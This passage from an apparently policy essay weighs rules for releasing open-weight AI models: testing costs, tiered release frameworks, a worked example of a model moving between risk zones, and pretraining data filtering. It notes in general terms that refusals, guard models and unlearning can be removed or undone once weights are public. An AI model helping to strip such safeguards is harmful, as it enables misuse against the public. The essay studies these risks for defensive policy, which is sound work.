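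Masnick also warns that required testing can turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. Sacks and other critics call such rules regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). If the tests cost $2 million, they would add 0.2 per cent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, and 20 per cent to the cost of one that took $10 million. Exempting weak models removes much of this burden, but a model that is cheap to train can still be dangerous, and a regulator would most want to test that one. Publicly funding the tests would meet the objection better than widening the exemption.

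A better argument that testing could work as a ban is that an open model may fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes. Suppose two models are equally good at planning attacks, and the closed one's refusals and monitoring stop 999 in 1,000 dangerous requests. Anyone can remove the open model's refusals, so its safeguards stop none of them. The two models would get the same result on a test of ability, but only the closed one may pass a test of how dangerous its release would be. A rule that requires the second kind of test could prevent the release of every frontier open model for as long as no safeguard survives modification, even if the rule treats open and closed models alike on paper.

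That would ban publishing dangerous abilities, and developers could avoid the ban by removing the ability or waiting until the world can cope with it. Whether different outcomes for open and closed models are unfair depends on whether their risks really differ, and how easily people have removed safeguards suggests that they do. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but expects restricted access to favour large companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. It recommends rules based on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone.

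### Two schemes that match openness to risk

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the burden of proof on developers more firmly than Amodei does. It proposes tiers of access in which a developer's freedom to publish depends on a rigorous risk assessment. It bases this proposal on how much open models differ. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times as large as others. Size is a rough guide to capability, so a single rule for all ten would be too strict for the small ones or too lax for the large ones.

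Under the proposal, developers can still share more capable models widely under the right conditions, but they restrict or withhold them where there are credible threats of misuse. They should open a model "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". A model may meet neither the condition for withholding nor the condition for release. Suppose evaluators find no credible threat from a new model, but also have no evidence that anyone could contain the harm if they are wrong. The word "only" suggests that the condition for release decides such a case, so the weights stay private.

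For a capable open model, that evidence is hard to produce. The developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after modification, or that outside defences would contain the harm. The model's refusals can't serve as evidence because people can train them away, and a licence that forbids harmful uses isn't enough. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a clear prohibition.

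The proposal is also meant to address inconsistency among developers. One company can decide that a model is too dangerous to release openly while another publishes an equivalent after minimal evaluation. Even companies with safety frameworks may not show that they followed them. In 2025, for example, Meta published its most advanced models with no public assessment against its own rules. A common standard would fix this, but only if it covered the least careful developers.

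The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026 is more detailed and sorts models into three zones, with more options between publishing and withholding. A developer may publish a green model with ordinary documentation, as long as the risk from altered copies is also broadly acceptable. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release to vetted partners, through a hosted service, or as downloads for approved users. If a model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of help with biological weapons, the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

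Tse and colleagues would choose the zone by weighing four things together:

- the environment in which people will use the model, including whether anyone can monitor them;
- the people who might cause harm with it, from ordinary users to teams with resources like the developer's own;
- the abilities that the most capable of these people could get out of it by further training;
- society's resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand and recover from the harm.

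The first three determine how much danger the release creates, and the last determines how much of that danger society can absorb. So the same model can be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year if defences improve.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer loses its controls once the weights are published. Z.AI, which publishes open models and stands to lose from stricter rules, co-wrote the document. This counts against the view that only companies with closed models want a stricter standard for open weights.

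The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier. Models ahead of it get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, models level with it get standard tests, and models well below it get lighter checks. This saves effort, but the frontier moves, so a model well below it in 2028 might be more capable than any model of 2026. The red lines are a safeguard because they refer to particular harms, but evaluators may not notice in a light check that a model has crossed one.

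### One model through the zones

Suppose a developer has a new model that programs very well and knows a moderate amount of biology. With its refusals in place, the model breaks into a simulated company network in 1 of 20 attempts. The developer's testers then train a private copy until it stops refusing, as an attacker would. The copy succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, compared with 4 of 20 for the best open model already available, altered in the same way.

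Under the framework, the developer should judge the model by the 6, because one skilled team could post the altered copy and ordinary users could then run it without the developer seeing. Hospitals and small companies would take months to fix the flaws it exploits. But the gain over the existing open model is modest, and the simulated network had no human defenders. Suppose the developer concludes that the model is yellow.

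The developer opens a hosted service to security companies, which use the model to find and repair flaws. After three months the testers repeat the experiment on networks with the repairs installed, and the altered copy succeeds in only 1 of 20 attempts. The model is unchanged, but resilience has improved, so the developer could move the model to green and publish the weights. But 20 attempts is a small sample. If the true success rate were 20 per cent, about 7 per cent of such experiments would still produce no more than one success, so a careful developer would run more attempts before relying on the improvement.

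Suppose the biology tests show that an altered copy of the model can guide a trained biologist past the step where most attempts to make a certain pathogen fail. Three months of software repairs would not reduce this risk. If the result crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release and can then train a new version without the relevant biology or keep the model as a closed service with strict controls.

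Now suppose the developer published the model as green, and a year later someone builds a tool that lets copies succeed in 16 of 20 attempts. The framework allows for moving a published model to the red zone, but the weights stay public, and the move gives no one the power to end the emergency. The developer can only warn people, ask hosting sites to remove copies, and help defenders.

Uncertain results are the hardest to classify. If the testers think that altered copies would succeed in between 10 and 50 per cent of real attacks, the best estimate might put the model in the yellow zone, the low end in green and the high end in red. Tse and colleagues say that estimates for open models are more uncertain and that developers should allow for this, but they recommend an overall judgement and don't specify which end of the range should decide. A proactionary and a precautionary developer could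 therefore both follow the framework and put the same model in different zones.

The framework's choice of risks also determines who bears the burden of proof. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They would add it if such evidence appeared. So although the framework is cautious about misuse, it requires objectors to prove harm first when the danger is loss of control. Max More would approve, while a follower of Jonas would ask why precautions against such a large danger should wait for evidence that may come only after publication.

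### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer may be able to avoid choosing between publishing and withholding by making a less dangerous model. Most methods for doing so modify a finished model, and attackers can undo the changes. The table lists several measures that Tse and colleagues discuss, with their main weaknesses once people have the weights.

| Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
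|---|---|---|
| Guard model | A second model screens requests and answers | Anyone who runs the weights can switch it off |
| Unlearning | Further training suppresses dangerous knowledge | Training on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back |
| Tamper-resistant training | Makes safeguards costly to remove | Developers haven't yet made it reliably robust |
| Separable modules | Confines some abilities to a part that the developer keeps | Researchers have shown it only at small scale |
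| Download for approved users | Admits people whom the developer has checked | One of them can pass on the file |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | Help trace a model's copies or its output | People can remove them, and tracing comes after the harm |

Some of these safeguards are still worth having. A guard model prevents accidents and casual misuse, and download checks can delay a criminal for some weeks. Separable modules would be better if they worked at full size, because the public file would lack the ability altogether. Amodei also points to research on this approach by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

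Filtering aims at the same result by simpler means. The developer removes dangerous documents from the training data so that the model never learns from them. The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. They then trained the filtered models, as an attacker might, on up to 300 million tokens (words and fragments of words) of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had received safeguards only after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

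*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect from an experiment at Anthropic. Filtering material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data cut the model's margin over random guessing on a test of such knowledge by about a third, without a noticeable loss of useful abilities.

Tse and colleagues write, correctly, that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned, but an attacker can still teach it for the first time. The attackers in *Deep Ignorance* stopped after 10,000 training steps, and someone with more computing power and a good collection of papers could continue. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that a user supplied, for example through a search tool. So filtering works best against people who don't know what to look for, and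 less well against trained biologists, who can supply the missing documents themselves.

In the largest practical test so far, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights in November 2026. According to Constantin's report on the release, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model.

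Both camps can use these figures. The release was somewhat safer than the model Moonshot could have published (81 against 90.5), and users lost little. But it was also a large step up from what attackers could download before (33). The second comparison matters more for the decision to publish, because the increase from 33 to 81 is what an attacker gains from the release.

Filtering probably works less well for hacking because the skill overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that understands how a program handles memory can often work out how to abuse it, even if it has never read about an attack. Knowledge of a particular virus is more self-contained, and removing it would affect few people who use the model for everyday tasks. But removing only some of the biology data may not be enough. OpenAI halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss with little apparent effect, and Tse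 and colleagues note that researchers still don't know which documents lead to which abilities.

When filtering does work, it also improves the evidence about a model. A failed attack by testers shows only that they didn't find a way to make the model dangerous. If they also know that the developer removed nearly every document on a subject from the training data, they have a reason to expect other people to fail too. This doesn't prove the model is safe, but a developer who had the burden of proof could offer it to a regulator as evidence.

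### Where the camps agree and where they part

Many people on both sides now accept some testing of the most capable models. Brooks, who defends open release by default, would accept outside evaluation before publication if it proves necessary. Amodei wants a legal duty to test, and Z.AI has endorsed a framework that requires developers to test altered copies. Almost everyone would exempt weak models. In the July industry letter, Microsoft and many other companies praise the testing that open weights allow outsiders to do, but outsiders can do most of it only after publication, so the letter offers less support for testing before publication than it seems to.

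Brooks and *Beyond the Binary* disagree about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. Brooks would let the developer publish unless the evidence of danger reaches a minimum level of confidence, whereas *Beyond the Binary* would have the developer wait for credible evidence that the risk is manageable. If the testers ran out of time or made too few attempts, a short delay can settle the matter, and even a proactionary could accept one. But more testing won't remove doubt about tools that nobody has invented yet, so a developer who must wait for that doubt to disappear will never publish.

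The camps also disagree about who should make the decision. A developer knows its model best but gains from releasing it. A regulator has no product to sell, but may be slow or open to lobbying, and the June order shows that it can act on reasons nobody else can examine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a proposed mandatory assessment would constrain developers only as far as CAISI, the government's testing centre, had the capacity to carry it out. A centre with too few testers will let models through unexamined if developers may go ahead after a deadline, and will keep safe models private if they must wait for an answer. The proposal relies on private assessors, but the institute thinks government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to cover.

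No American regulator could decide for every developer, because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, since an epidemic would endanger it too. There is less reason to expect cooperation on hacking, because governments hack each other. Without an agreement, a strict American rule would delay American open models while Chinese ones remained available, and Hedlin's warning about leaving the field to others would apply.

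The last disagreement is about when a restriction should end, which proposals on both sides cover in less detail than testing. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must justify the request. Proactionaries would want the restriction to lapse unless the regulator renewed it. Suppose a regulator holds back a model for 90 days because a test was inconclusive. If the restriction then lapses by default, the regulator has to find new evidence or let the developer publish. If it lasts until the developer proves the model safe, and tests can't prove safety, the restriction becomes permanent even though no one decided to ban the model.

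A fixed end date for a release restriction suits hacking risks better than biological ones, because defenders can repair many software flaws in 90 days but may make no progress against an epidemic in that time. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, it would make more sense to keep the restriction until a condition is met, such as working screening of DNA orders at the main suppliers, provided somebody has the duty and the money to meet it.
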